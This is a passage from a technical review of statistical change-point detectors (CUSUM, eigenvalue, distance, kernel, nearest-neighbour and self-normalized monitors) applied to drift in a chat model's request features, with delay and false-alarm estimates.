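Li and Li's test is the only monitor in the table that responds to all four changes, but for three of them a simpler monitor is several times faster. An operator could reasonably combine squared distance for a general increase in variance, separate variance CUSUMs for single features, and Li and Li's test for correlations. Each of the three monitors would then need an ARL of about 900,000 to keep the overall rate at one false alarm per 300,000 requests.

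Any method that considers each feature's distribution separately will miss a change that affects only the correlations between features. *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (2026) describes an online test for changes in the features' individual distributions, pooled over all features, so the test should have the same limitation.

Li and Li's formula implies that their procedure can detect a change in the mean, although they write that it cannot. The formula subtracts the training sample's mean from every observation, including those after the change. A shift in the mean therefore affects the dot products in the same way as extra variance in the direction of the shift. For the shift of size 1.6, the bound gives a delay of about 250 requests.

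### The largest change in any direction

The covariance test in Moen's grid method looks for the direction in which the variance has changed most. For each candidate change point, it computes the difference between the sample covariance matrices before and after that point, and takes the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference. It divides this eigenvalue by the largest variance in any direction before the candidate, and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The test assumes independent data with mean zero and light tails.

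The delay is at most of the order of max(p, log 2τ)/ω², where p is the number of features, τ is the change point, and ω is the largest change in variance in any direction, divided by the largest variance before or after the change. For a change after a month, log 2τ is 13, so with 64 features p determines the bound. Going from 64 features to 3,584 would multiply the bound by 56. Moen proves that this rate is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for changes of small or moderate relative size that affect many features.

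If only k features are involved, a second, sparse version of the test has a bound on the order of k² log(max(p, 2τ)) divided by the square of a similar relative change. For a new correlation between two features, the numerator is about 53, whether there are 64 features or 3,584. The sparse version is hardly worthwhile for the chat model's 64 features but could save a lot of time on raw activations. However, it requires solving an optimization problem for every candidate, and even the ordinary version takes on the order of p³ operations per candidate.

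Dividing by the largest variance makes the test insensitive to changes in directions with smaller variance. If every pair of the chat model's features has a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 19.9 in one direction and 0.7 in all the others. A doubling from 0.7 to 1.4 gives ω = 0.035. After whitening, the same change gives ω = 0.5, which makes the bound about 200 times smaller.

Moen's application to exchange rates shows how much the threshold depends on the tails of the data used to set it. Moen applied the detector to daily changes in ten currencies between 2000 and 2026. With a threshold set on simulated Gaussian data, the detector raised six alarms, four of them between October and December 2008, during the financial crisis. With a threshold set on heavy-tailed data, it raised two.

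### A CUSUM built from eigenvalues

Bao, Cheong and colleagues (2026), in *A spectral approach for online covariance change point detection*, use formulas from random matrix theory to account for the errors in estimated eigenvalues. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Estimate one covariance matrix from the baseline and another from all later observations, starting with an initial batch.
2. Multiply the inverse of the baseline matrix by the later matrix and calculate the eigenvalues of the product. These are the same relative eigenvalues that whitening gives.
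3. Apply a function f to each eigenvalue and add up the results.
4. After each new observation, record how much this sum has changed, subtract the change expected from an unchanged stream, and divide by its standard deviation.
5. Add up these standardized changes, multiply the total by a weight that falls over time, and raise an alarm if its absolute value exceeds a threshold.

With no change, the running total behaves approximately like a random walk, so one can calculate a threshold that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

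The choice of f determines which changes the monitor can detect. With f(x) = x, it adds up the eigenvalues and misses the same changes as the whitened squared distance. Bao and colleagues prove that f(x) = log(1 + x) also detects changes that leave the average eigenvalue at 1, but these take longer to detect. If n is the number of observations before monitoring starts, the delay for a late change of this kind is of order √n, compared with log n when the average eigenvalue changes.

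In simulations with 100 features and 300 initial observations, the logarithm was also better for ordinary increases in variance. When every variance rose by 10% soon after monitoring began, detecting the change took 54 observations on average with the logarithm, compared with 115 for f(x) = x. The target false-alarm probability was 5%, and the simulated probability with the recommended settings was 6.3% for Gaussian data and 8.9% for Student's t with ten degrees of freedom. With f(x) = x², it was between 12% and 17% for most of the weights tested.

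These simulations do not test whether the monitor can detect a change in correlation alone. In the scenario that Bao and colleagues call a correlation change, every variance also doubles. Raising the correlation between neighboring features from 0.05 to 0.45 barely changed the monitor's delay, which suggests that the monitor was responding mostly to the variances.

They also compared the monitor with Li and Li's test on 50 features. For a 10% rise in every variance, the monitor took 82 observations and detected the change in 99% of runs, while Li and Li's test took 402 and detected it in 33%. But they gave Li and Li's test a window of 100 and a threshold of 3.95, and by Li and Li's formula, the test needs a rise of about 20% at those settings. A longer window would have made the comparison fairer. For a 50% rise, Li and Li's test detected the change in almost every run but still took 79 observations,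 compared with 11 for the monitor.

The monitor's baseline must contain more observations than there are features, because otherwise its covariance matrix has no inverse. The change must also come within a period comparable in length to the baseline. A month of the chat model's traffic is 60 times the size of its baseline, so the operator would have to follow Bao and colleagues' suggestion and enlarge the baseline as monitoring continues.

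The monitor is also designed for data with mean zero, and it never subtracts an average. Suppose answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100. The baseline matrix then records 300² + 100² = 100,000 for answer length instead of its variance of 10,000. If the variance doubles, the recorded value rises by only 10%. Subtracting the baseline mean from every request fixes this, but a later shift in the mean will still look like extra variance. The shift of size 1.6 raises the average relative eigenvalue from 1 to 1.04, so with f(x) = x the monitor responds as it would to a 4% rise in every variance.

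### When the new covariance matrix has to be estimated

Since the operator does not know the new distribution, a likelihood-ratio CUSUM can use a mean and covariance matrix estimated from a window of recent requests. With 64 features, this requires estimating 2,144 numbers.

*High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (Malinas, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how error in estimating the new distribution affects detection delay for Gaussian data with a known baseline distribution. Let D be the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old, and E the KL divergence of the true new distribution from the estimated one. The delay is then approximately log(ARL)/(D − E). Estimation error therefore slows the growth of the running sum after a change, and if E exceeds D, the sum tends to fall instead.

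For the chat model, E is roughly 2,144/(2n) when the ordinary sample estimates are computed from a window of n requests. A 5% rise in every variance gives a D of 0.039, so the sum would rise on average only if the window held more than about 28,000 requests, which is nearly three days of traffic. The squared distance needs only 315 requests because it estimates a single number.

Shrinkage reduces E. Malinas and colleagues prove that one of Ledoit and Wolf's estimators gives the shortest delay, in the limit, among all estimators that keep the sample covariance matrix's eigenvectors and adjust only its eigenvalues. When every variance rises equally, ideal shrinkage would give all the eigenvalues the same, correct value. The remaining error would come from the estimated mean, and a window of about 830 requests would be enough for the sum to start climbing.

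The paper contains no simulations, and its proof of the delay formula requires the window to be much smaller than the square root of the threshold. The chat model's threshold is 12.6, so the window would have to be much smaller than four requests, which is impractical. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to the delay. The guarantee that the ARL is at least e to the power of the threshold does not depend on this condition.

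### Testing mean and covariance together

An operator who does not know whether the mean or the covariance will change could test for each separately, allowing each test half the permitted error rate. *Simultaneous Detection and Localization of Mean and Covariance Changes in High Dimensions* describes a more powerful way to combine the two tests when all the data has already been collected. The method computes one statistic from the squared distance between the average vectors before and after each possible change point, and another from the squared Frobenius norm of the difference between the covariance matrices. It corrects both for random error and sums each over all possible change points.

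The paper proves that with no change, the two statistics become independent and normal as the numbers of observations and features grow. The test can therefore convert them to p-values and combine these with Fisher's method, which adds −2 log p for each. With no change, the total has a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom and exceeds 9.49 5% of the time. If both p-values are 0.08, the total is 10.1 and the test reports a change, whereas two separate tests at 2.5% each would not.

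The two statistics are independent only if the data are not too skewed, because in skewed data the same extreme values would affect both. The theory also assumes that observations are independent over time and that the variation is not concentrated in a few directions. In simulations with 200 observations and 100 to 300 features, the error rate was between 4.2% and 7.4% for a target of 5%.

In simulations where both the mean and the covariance changed, the combined test detected the change more often than separate tests with a corrected error rate. The separate test for the mean lost power as the covariance change grew, and vice versa. The combined test is less suitable for changes in only a few coordinates, because both of its statistics sum squares over all coordinates.

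The paper does not provide an online version, but Moen's supplement has an online test for a change in the mean, the covariance or both. It uses a likelihood ratio instead of Fisher's method. For each candidate change point on the grid, the test compares a single Gaussian for the whole stream with separate Gaussians before and after the candidate. It needs no baseline, but it needs at least as many requests on each side of the candidate as there are features.

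The main difficulty is setting the threshold. Moen suggests an approximate one from the chi-squared distribution but warns that it may be poor when there are few requests on one side of the candidate change. With 64 features, the suggested threshold after a month of monitoring is about 2,680 for a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. But when nothing has changed, the likelihood-ratio statistic for a candidate 70 requests ago averages about 3,700, so a false alarm is almost certain. The chat model's operator would have to exclude recent candidates or use simulation to set a separate threshold for each candidate's age.

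## Testing mean and variance together from distances between observations

Moen's combined test requires estimating a covariance matrix on each side of every candidate change point. A test based on distances between requests can cover both mean and variance without estimating any matrix. Sun, Papagiannouli and Spokoiny (2022), in *High dimensional change-point detection*, split a moving window of 2n requests in half and add up the squared distances between all pairs of requests, once for the whole window and once for each half. They treat the requests as points in a graph with a line between every pair, and call their statistics *graph-spanning ratios*.

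### Why the sums reveal both kinds of change

For any N vectors, the squared distances between all pairs add up to N times the sum of squared distances from the mean. To see this, let a₁, …, a_N be the vectors after subtracting their mean. The squared distance between two of them is ‖aᵢ‖² + ‖aⱼ‖² − 2aᵢ·aⱼ. Summed over all i and j, the squared lengths give 2NΣ‖aᵢ‖², and the dot products add up to zero because the a's do. This counts every pair twice, so the sum over pairs is half of it, NΣ‖aᵢ‖².

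Let A and B be the pair sums for the earlier and later halves, W the pair sum for the whole window, and D the distance between the means of the two halves. The squared deviations from the window's mean consist of those within each half plus (n/2)D². Multiplying by 2n, the number of requests in the window, gives

W = 2(A + B) + n²D².

Sun and colleagues therefore use W/(A + B), which equals 2 + n²D²/(A + B), to detect a change in the mean. They use B/A to detect a rise in variance and A/B to detect a fall.

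Suppose a single feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in the earlier half and 4, 6 and 8 in the later half. Then A = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and B = 4 + 4 + 16 = 24. The means are 2 and 6, so n²D² = 9 × 16 = 144 and W = 60 + 144 = 204. The mean ratio is 204/30 = 6.8, and B/A is 4. With a 5% error rate for each ratio, the thresholds are 5.9 for the mean ratio and 19 for B/A, so only the mean ratio raises an alarm. With only three values in each half, a fourfold difference in variance is weak evidence of a change.

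A rise in spread can look like a shift in the mean when we use the sum of squares Q. The mean ratio is less prone to this error because D² and A + B grow in the same proportion on average when the spread grows, so their ratio stays about the same.

This works only when the two parts of the window are equally long. *High-Dimensional Change Point Detection via Graph Spanning Ratios* (Papagiannouli, Sun and Spokoiny, 2025) allows the split to fall anywhere in the window, so the test can react before a change reaches the middle. But if every variance doubles for the last 10 requests in a window of 100, and the split is at the change, the part of the mean ratio that measures D² is 74% higher on average, even though no mean has changed. With 64 independent features, that increase is about four standard deviations.

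Implementations of the 2025 version should use the mean ratio from the appendix, where the later part has the factor 2n/(2n − k) for a split after k requests. The main text gives this factor as n/(n − k), which is wrong for every permitted split and undefined for a split in the middle. The printed variance ratio also averages about (2n − k)/k instead of 1 when nothing has changed, so each split needs its own threshold.

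### What the thresholds guarantee

Sun and colleagues prove that their ratios are pivotal, meaning that when nothing has changed, the ratios' distribution does not depend on the unknown mean and variance. The proof assumes that requests are independent and normally distributed, and that the d features are uncorrelated and have the same variance. This shared variance multiplies the numerator and denominator of each ratio, so it cancels. The variance ratios follow an F distribution, the distribution of the ratio of two independent variance estimates, with (n − 1)d degrees of freedom for each half. The mean ratio minus 2, multiplied by n − 1, follows an F distribution with d and 2(n − 1)d degrees of freedom. Because these distributions are known, an operator can look up the thresholds without collecting a baseline. One corollary in the appendix divides the variance threshold by n − 1, which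 contradicts the main result and would cause almost constant alarms.

If the features have different variances, the same formulas hold approximately with the effective rank in place of d. This is also true of correlated features, because rotating the data onto its principal axes leaves all distances unchanged. But the operator then has to estimate the effective rank, so the test now depends on an unknown quantity. Suppose the operator sets the variance threshold for 64 independent features and a false-alarm probability of 1 in 300,000 per window. If the effective rank is only 8, the actual probability is about 1 in 18. Heavy tails also raise the false-alarm probability, to about 1 in 80 for 64 independent features that follow the t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

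The F thresholds apply to a single position of the window. Sun and colleagues divide the permitted error among the three ratios and the window lengths, but this does not account for the window's many positions. For live monitoring, they simulate a record of fixed length from a normal distribution, move the window along it, and note the largest value of each ratio. They repeat this many times and set the threshold at a high quantile of these maxima.

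The resulting guarantee covers a record of that length, and neither version of the paper reports an ARL. In the 2022 online simulation, each record had 100 observations and the permitted error rate was 6%. At that rate, the chat model's operator would get about six false alarms a day. To reach an ARL of 300,000, the operator could set the threshold by simulation, as for ocd.

Papagiannouli and colleagues replace the simulated normal data with resampled baseline data so the method can handle unknown distributions. Their proof for a single window requires n to be much larger than d², which is 4,096 for the chat model. Their simulations use as few as 35 observations per half with up to 500 features, so the theorem does not cover them. The extension to a moving window is also doubtful. Its proof bounds the error for the maximum over all positions by the error for one position, but the maximum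 also depends on how the overlapping windows are correlated.

### How much power the ratios have

Papagiannouli and colleagues compared the ratios with four other tests on normal data. They placed any change at the midpoint of the window and allowed a 2.5% false-positive rate. Their score is the square root of the product of accuracy and the share of changes detected, so a perfect score is 1. The table shows the results for 35 observations in each half. The mean change shifts every feature by 1/∛d, and the variance change doubles the variance of every feature.

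| Test | Mean, 10 features | Mean, 500 features | Variance, 10 features | Variance, 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-spanning ratios | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.67 | cannot run | 0.61 | cannot run |
| Hotelling's T² | 0.99 | cannot run | 0.13 | cannot run |
| Counting graph edges | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Kernel | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The likelihood ratio test and Hotelling's T², a classical test for a shift in the mean, need more observations than features. The kernel test improved greatly with longer windows. With 50 observations in each half of the window, it scored 0.99 for the variance change in 500 features.

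These changes suit the ratios because they affect every feature equally and become easier to detect as features are added. With 500 features, doubling every variance moves the logarithm of B/A by about 45 standard deviations. With the chat model's 64 features and the same window, a 5% rise in every variance would move it by about one standard deviation. The simulations also don't measure detection delay, since the change is already in the best possible position when the test runs.

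We can estimate the delay from the F distributions. If the chat model's features are independent, detecting a 5% rise in every variance takes about 530 requests in each half, compared with a delay of 315 requests for the squared distance from a known baseline mean. At an effective rank of 8, it takes about 4,300 in each half. Detecting a mean shift of size 1.6 takes about 50 requests in each half, twice as many as with Q, because the earlier half's average is as noisy as the later half's.

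The half-window must be at least this long because the earlier half is a moving baseline and soon fills with new data. Longer windows need not be slow to compute. Sun and colleagues give a running time of order n²d per window, or about 18 million operations for n = 530 and d = 64, but the identity above lets us replace the pairwise comparisons with running totals of each feature and its square. Updating these totals takes only a few hundred operations.

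### Changes that the ratios miss

The average squared distance between independent vectors X and Y is

E‖X − Y‖² = ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖² + tr Σ_X + tr Σ_Y,

where the μ's are the means and each trace is a total variance. Covariances do not appear in this formula, so a change in correlation alone does not move the ratios in any consistent direction. The same is true if one feature's variance rises and another's falls by the same amount.

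Such a change can still cause an alarm by accident. If every pair of features develops a correlation of 0.3, the later half's pair sum fluctuates more, and B/A exceeds its threshold at about one in 100 window positions instead of one in 300,000.

The ratios are also slow to detect changes in a few features. If one of 64 variances doubles, the total variance rises by 1.6%, and each half of the window needs about 5,300 requests to detect the change, whereas a separate variance CUSUM for each feature needs 109 requests.

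### Distance and kernel tests that can detect any change

Using ordinary distances instead of squared ones makes it possible to detect any change in distribution. If X and X′ come from before the change and Y and Y′ from after it, the *energy distance* is

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

As Song explains, the energy distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same, provided that the average distances between observations are finite. If it used squared distances, the variances would cancel and leave only twice the squared mean shift.

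The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is similar but uses a kernel, a function that measures how alike two observations are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2h²)), where h sets the distance at which similarity fades. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the old data, plus the average within the new data, minus twice the average between them. With a suitable kernel, the energy distance is twice the squared MMD, so tests based on the two give the same results if their thresholds are set the same way.

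Song tested an energy scan on records of 120 observations with a change in the middle. The table shows how often it detected three kinds of change at a 5% error rate:

| Change | 5 features | 50 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of one feature shifts by 0.8 | 84% | 36% | 16% |
| Every standard deviation rises to 1.25 | 19% | 88% | 100% |
| Most vectors shrink and the rest grow, with the same mean and covariance | 6% | 70% | 97% |

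The graph-spanning ratios would give no consistent signal for the change in the last row, because it does not change the total variance. But sensitivity to many kinds of change reduces a test's power to detect simpler ones. With 200 features, a test that looked only for the largest before-and-after difference in any feature's average detected the shift in one feature 67% of the time, compared with 16% for the energy scan.

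The energy distance loses much of its sensitivity to covariance when there are many features. Two of the chat model's baseline vectors are typically about 11.3 apart, give or take 1. Over such a narrow range, the ordinary distance is almost a linear function of the squared distance, and so carries nearly the same information. For normal data, a second-order approximation to the energy distance is

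δ²/√T + (F²/2 + V²/4)/T^(3/2),

where δ is the size of the mean shift, F the Frobenius norm of the change in the covariance matrix, V the change in total variance, and T the average squared distance between baseline vectors, here 128. The terms for changes in spread are therefore divided by an extra factor of 128, while most of the random error still comes from the means.

The next table uses this approximation to estimate how many requests each half of a window must contain. As before, the estimates assume that the features are independent before the change and that the false-alarm probability is 1/300,000 per window.

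| Change in the chat model's 64 features | Graph-spanning ratios | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift of size 1.6 | 50 | 50 |
| Every variance rises by 5% | 530 | 6,300 |
| One variance doubles | 5,300 | 22,000 |
| Every pair acquires a correlation of 0.3 | not detected | 90 |
| One pair acquires a correlation of 0.5 | not detected | 66,000 |

A Gaussian kernel has the same weakness if its bandwidth h is close to the typical distance between observations, which is the usual choice. Song notes that h affects which kinds of change the test can detect, but trying several values means adjusting the threshold to account for the search.

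For live streams, according to Song, the online kernel CUSUM of Wei and Xie compares recent windows of several lengths with a fixed reference sample. It has approximate formulas for the ARL and the delay, and the computation per observation does not grow over time. A simpler distance-based CUSUM would calculate each request's average distance from the baseline requests and test for a change in the mean of that distance. For 64 features, this would behave much like the squared distance from the baseline mean, so it would lose most of the kernel method's ability to detect different kinds of change.

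Computing distances is practical at 10,000 requests a day. Comparing a new request with all 5,000 baseline requests takes about 320,000 multiplications, a small fraction of the computation needed to generate an answer. Setting the threshold by simulation takes more computation, since a single stream of 300,000 requests would require calculating 1.5 billion distances.

### Counting nearest neighbors

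A test can also use only which observations are closest to one another. Chen (2016), in *Sequential change-point detection based on nearest neighbors*, recommends applying such a test to a window containing a fixed number of recent observations, so that its power does not depend on when the change occurs. The test links each observation to its k nearest neighbors in the window and counts the links that cross a candidate change point. If the distribution has changed, observations from the same side tend to be closer together, so fewer links cross.

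This reasoning can fail when the spread changes. Chu and Chen (2018), in *Sequential Change-point Detection for High-dimensional and non-Euclidean Data*, simulated a mean shift in 100 features, with and without a fall in the standard deviation from 1 to 0.75 at the same time. Chen's scan took longer to detect the shift when the spread also fell. Without the mean shift, the average squared distance is 200 between two old observations, 156 between an old and a new one, and 112 between two new ones. Most of the old observations' nearest neighbors are therefore new observations, and many links cross the change point.

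Chu and Chen address this by counting the links within each side separately. A shift in the mean raises both counts above their expected values, while a change in spread raises one and lowers the other. Their generalized statistic standardizes a weighted sum of the counts and the difference between them, then adds the squares of the two results. Another version takes the larger of the standardized sum and the absolute value of the standardized difference. In the same simulation, the new statistics detected the shift sooner when the spread also fell.

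Song's simulations show that the choice of statistic also affects the estimated time of the change. In the simulations with 200 features where most vectors shrank and the rest grew after observation 60, the count of crossing links detected 499 of 500 changes but typically placed them at observation 34. The generalized statistic, which used the same links, detected all 500, with a median estimate of 61.

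Chu and Chen also derive approximate formulas for the ARL, so an operator does not need to know the distribution of the data. With windows of 200 observations and a target ARL of 10,000, the corrected threshold for the larger-of-two statistic was within about 0.1 of the simulated one. The ARL grows roughly as exp(b²/2) with the threshold b, so an error of 0.1 near b = 4.8 changes the ARL by about 60%. The formula for the generalized statistic is uncorrected and was much less accurate in some settings.

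Keeping only the nearest neighbors discards information about weak changes. Papagiannouli and colleagues simulated 30-node networks in which the probability of a connection changed by 1/48. The graph-spanning ratios scored 0.74 when they used all pairs of observations and 0.26 when they used nearest neighbors. The scans also become less sensitive when many features are irrelevant. In Song's simulations, five features acquired correlations of 0.6. The count of crossing links detected this change 90% of the time when there were no other features, but 6% of the time when there were 195 others.

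### Spread for objects that are not vectors

All these methods need only a distance, so they can also compare objects that have no natural average, such as networks. The *Fréchet mean* of a set of objects is the object with the smallest average squared distance to them, and the *Fréchet variance* is that smallest average. For vectors with the usual distance, these are the ordinary mean and the total variance.

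Suppose an operator records which AI agents exchange messages each day. Let the distance between two daily networks be the square root of the number of links in which they differ. The Fréchet mean contains the links present on more than half of the days, and the Fréchet variance is the average number of links in which a daily network differs from that mean. If the agents' contacts become more erratic, the variance can rise while the mean stays the same.

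The choice of distance determines which changes such a test can detect. Song simulated sequences of covariance matrices, each estimated from 40 measurements. Halfway through each sequence, the true matrix rotated but kept its eigenvalues. A scan that used distances between the full matrices detected all 500 changes. A scan that used only the eigenvalues detected 3%, less than the 5% expected from false alarms alone.

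## Setting the threshold with a pivotal statistic

A threshold that suits one kind of data can be badly wrong for another. With its threshold at 12.6, the chat model's variance CUSUM raises at most about one false alarm a month on normally distributed data, but at least three a day on data from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The graph-spanning ratios avoid this problem because they are *pivotal*, meaning that when nothing has changed, their distribution does not depend on anything unknown about the data. However, they are pivotal only if the features are normally distributed, are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

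Few statistics are exactly pivotal, but many become pivotal in the limit as the sample grows. Suppose the operator knows a feature's mean and standard deviation, standardizes its values, and adds them up over a month of 300,000 independent requests. The running sum, divided by √300,000, behaves like a *Brownian motion*, a continuous random path whose movement over any stretch of time has a normal distribution with variance equal to the length of the stretch, where the month is one unit of time. This holds whether the feature's values are normal, heavy-tailed with a finite variance, or only 0 and 1, because each value contributes very little to the sum.

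A Brownian motion has a 5% chance of moving more than 2.24 from its starting point, in either direction, within one unit of time. If the operator raises an alarm when the running sum moves more than 2.24 × √300,000 = 1,227 from zero, the chance of a false alarm during the month is about 5%, whatever the distribution of the feature.

### Comparing new data with a baseline

In practice, the operator has to estimate the mean from a baseline and may not know when monitoring will end. Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996) proposed a scheme for this situation in *Monitoring Structural Change*. They pointed out that repeating an ordinary test is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that a standardized average will at some point exceed any fixed limit. Their scheme instead uses a limit that rises fast enough during monitoring to bound the chance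 of ever raising a false alarm.

Gösmann, Kley and Dette (2019), in *A new approach for open-end sequential change point monitoring*, describe a simple version by Horváth and others. Let m be the number of baseline requests and k the number of requests since then. The operator calculates

R(k) = (k/√m) × |average of the k new values − baseline average| / σ

and raises an alarm if R(k) exceeds 2.24 × (1 + k/m). For independent requests, σ is the feature's standard deviation. Statisticians call this a CUSUM too, but it compares two averages and never resets to zero.

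The factor 1 + k/m makes it possible to monitor indefinitely. The difference between the two averages has variance σ²(1/k + 1/m), so R(k)/(1 + k/m) has a variance of about k/(m + k), which starts near 0 and approaches 1 as k grows. The statistic behaves like a Brownian motion at time k/(m + k), so unlimited monitoring corresponds to the time interval from 0 to 1, and the constant is again 2.24.

The scheme also works for spread if the operator replaces each value with its squared deviation from the baseline mean. The constant stays at 2.24 for both normal and heavy-tailed data, and heavy tails lengthen the detection delay instead of causing extra false alarms. With a baseline of 5,000, if the variance doubles at the start of monitoring, the scheme detects the change after about 230 requests for normal data and 490 for the t distribution.

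Late changes take far longer to detect. A common variant makes the limit lower at the start by multiplying it by (k/(m + k))ᵇ, where b is between 0 and ½, and raises the constant to compensate. The table shows approximate delays for a mean shift of 0.5 standard deviations, ignoring random variation:

| b | Constant | Change at the start | Change after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 338 requests | 20,600 requests |
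| 0.25 | 2.39 | 141 requests | 22,000 requests |
| 0.45 | 2.80 | 50 requests | 26,000 requests |

An ordinary CUSUM with an ARL of 300,000 needs about 101 requests to detect the change, no matter when it occurs. The two-day delays in the last column result from limiting false alarms over an unlimited time with a baseline of only half a day.

Other statistics are better at detecting late changes. In simulations by Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000), monitors that used moving estimates compared favorably with the 1996 scheme when the change came late. Gösmann, Kley and Dette's monitor compares the averages before and after every candidate change point, so the earlier monitoring data can improve the estimate of the old mean. The constant for b = 0 rises to 2.50. In one of their settings with a baseline of 100, the monitor detected a shift of 0.3 in 62.8% of runs, compared with 42.4% for R(k).

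### Monitoring with and without a fixed end

*Open-ended* monitoring continues until an alarm, while *fixed-end* monitoring stops after a planned period. The limit can be lower in fixed-end monitoring because it has to hold only until the period ends. If the period is as long as the baseline, the clock k/(m + k) reaches ½, and the constant falls from 2.24 to 2.24 × √½ = 1.58. For the chat model, a month is 60 times as long as the baseline, so the constant falls only to 2.22.

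A fixed end also means that the guarantee covers only one monitoring run. If the operator collects a new baseline and restarts the monitor every month, with a 5% false-alarm probability per run, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%.

The chat model's operator chose an ARL of 300,000 instead of a false-alarm probability. That ARL corresponds to a 63% chance of a false alarm in a month. At that probability, the constant would be about 1.0 instead of 2.22, and the delays in the first row of the table would be less than half as long.

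### The long-run variance

Successive requests may resemble each other, for example because one user sends several in a row. High values then tend to follow high values, and the running sum strays farther from zero than it would for independent data. The *long-run variance* measures this effect. It equals

C₀ + 2(C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + …),

where C₀ is the ordinary variance and Cₕ is the covariance between values h requests apart. The σ in R(k) should be the square root of this quantity. If the correlation is 0.7 between neighboring values and 0.7ʰ between values h requests apart, the long-run variance is 5.7 times the ordinary one. An operator who used the ordinary variance would have a 68% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%.

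The long-run variance is hard to estimate because the sum has no end but the baseline does. Leaving out distant covariances usually makes the estimate too small, while including them adds random error. The operator has to choose how many to include, known as the bandwidth, and how much weight to give each. Gösmann, Kley and Dette measured the consequences for R(k) with a neighbor correlation of 0.7 and a target of 5%:

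| Baseline | False alarms with estimated long-run variance | False alarms with true long-run variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.0% | 4.1% |
| 200 | 10.5% | 3.5% |
| 400 | 7.8% | 3.6% |

*Open-end nonparametric sequential change-point detection based on the retrospective CUSUM statistic* (2020) attributes most of the excess false alarms in its simulations to the same difficulty. With many features, the operator needs a long-run covariance matrix, which is even harder to estimate.

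### Self-normalization

*Self-normalization* avoids this estimate by dividing the statistic by a quantity that depends on the long-run variance in the same way. Let Sₜ be the sum of the first t baseline values, and let

V = (1/m²) × Σ (Sₜ − (t/m)Sₘ)²,

where the sum runs over t from 1 to m. Each term measures how far the baseline's running sum strays from a straight line between its start and end. Dependence makes this sum stray farther, in the same proportion as it does R(k). For a long baseline, V is approximately σ² times a random quantity with a known distribution. If the operator replaces σ with √V in R(k), the unknown σ cancels, and there is no bandwidth to choose.

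The cancellation requires a constant long-run variance. If the variance drifts over time, the limit no longer contains a single factor σ that could cancel (Heinrichs, 2025, *Self-Normalization for CUSUM-based Change Detection in Locally Stationary Time Series*). Heinrichs constructs a different statistic for that case, but only for finished records.

Self-normalization reduces power because V stays random however long the baseline is. The 5% constant for R(k) rises from 2.24 to about 8.2, mostly because √V is usually much smaller than σ. In the median baseline, √V is 0.345σ, so the new limit is equivalent to 2.8 on the old scale, up from 2.24. Detecting a shift of 0.5 at the start then takes about 430 requests instead of 338. In the 5% of baselines with the largest V, it takes more than 900.

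A small V makes false alarms more likely. In the 5% of baselines with the smallest V, the chance of a false alarm is at least 24%. The guaranteed 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the baselines the operator might have collected, and the rate for the one actually collected may be much lower or higher.

*A likelihood ratio approach to sequential change point detection* (Dette and Gösmann, 2018) brought self-normalization into sequential monitoring that ends at a fixed time. A self-normalized test also exists for spread, but only for data that has already been collected. The test, from *Two-Sample and Change-Point Inference for Non-Euclidean Valued Time Series* (Jiang, Zhu and Shao, 2023), divides the difference between two samples' Fréchet variances by a measure of how much this difference fluctuates as the samples grow. It requires each sample's Fréchet mean and the distances from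 the observations to that mean, but not coordinates.

### A monitor for any change in distribution

Zhang, Kutta and Shao (2026), in *Online Change-Point Monitoring for Object-valued Time Series*, apply self-normalization to live data through distances. Their monitor can detect any lasting change in the distribution of single observations, whether in average, spread or shape, if the baseline and the time after the change are long enough. The observations may be vectors, networks or whole distributions. With a baseline of m observations, the monitor works as follows:

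1. Convert the distance d between every two observations into a similarity, exp(−d).
2. After k observations, counting the baseline, give each one a score equal to its average similarity to all k.
3. For each possible change point s after the baseline, add up the first s scores, subtract s/k times the sum of all k scores, and divide by √m.
4. Take the largest absolute value over all s and divide it by √V, with V calculated from the similarities within the baseline.
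5. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds the threshold.

The scores are single numbers, so step 3 is an ordinary comparison of averages, and σ cancels as before. The 5% threshold depends only on how long monitoring lasts relative to the baseline. If the record ends at five times the baseline's length, the threshold is about 13.3.

To see why the scores respond to any change, let a be the share of the k observations that come from after it. The average score of the new observations minus that of the old ones is then

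(similarity of new to old − similarity of old to old) + a × MMD²,

where each similarity is an average over pairs and MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy between the two distributions. Since a grows as new data arrive, this difference can be zero at only one moment.

The formula also shows a weakness that matters for vectors. If only the average shifts, the bracket equals −½ MMD², so the whole difference is (a − ½) × MMD². This difference shrinks as new data arrive, reaches zero when they make up half the record, and then grows with the opposite sign. A change in spread usually affects the bracket more.

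We can estimate the effect for the chat model with 64 independent features, a median V, a threshold of 13.3 and distances divided by their typical value of 11.3. Detecting a 5% rise in every variance that starts right after the baseline takes about 1,500 requests, compared with 315 for the CUSUM on squared distance. Detecting a mean shift of size 1.6 takes about 12,000 requests, compared with 25 for the sum of squares. An operator who uses this monitor should therefore run a separate test for shifts in the average.

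In a related result, Zhang and colleagues prove that making the baseline four times as long normally halves the smallest change the monitor can detect. If the bracket is zero, the baseline must be 16 times as long to halve the smallest detectable change. They reduce the problem by adding a small multiple of a direct comparison between old and new data. In one setting, this raised the share of changes detected by more than 30 percentage points.

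#### False alarms and power in simulations

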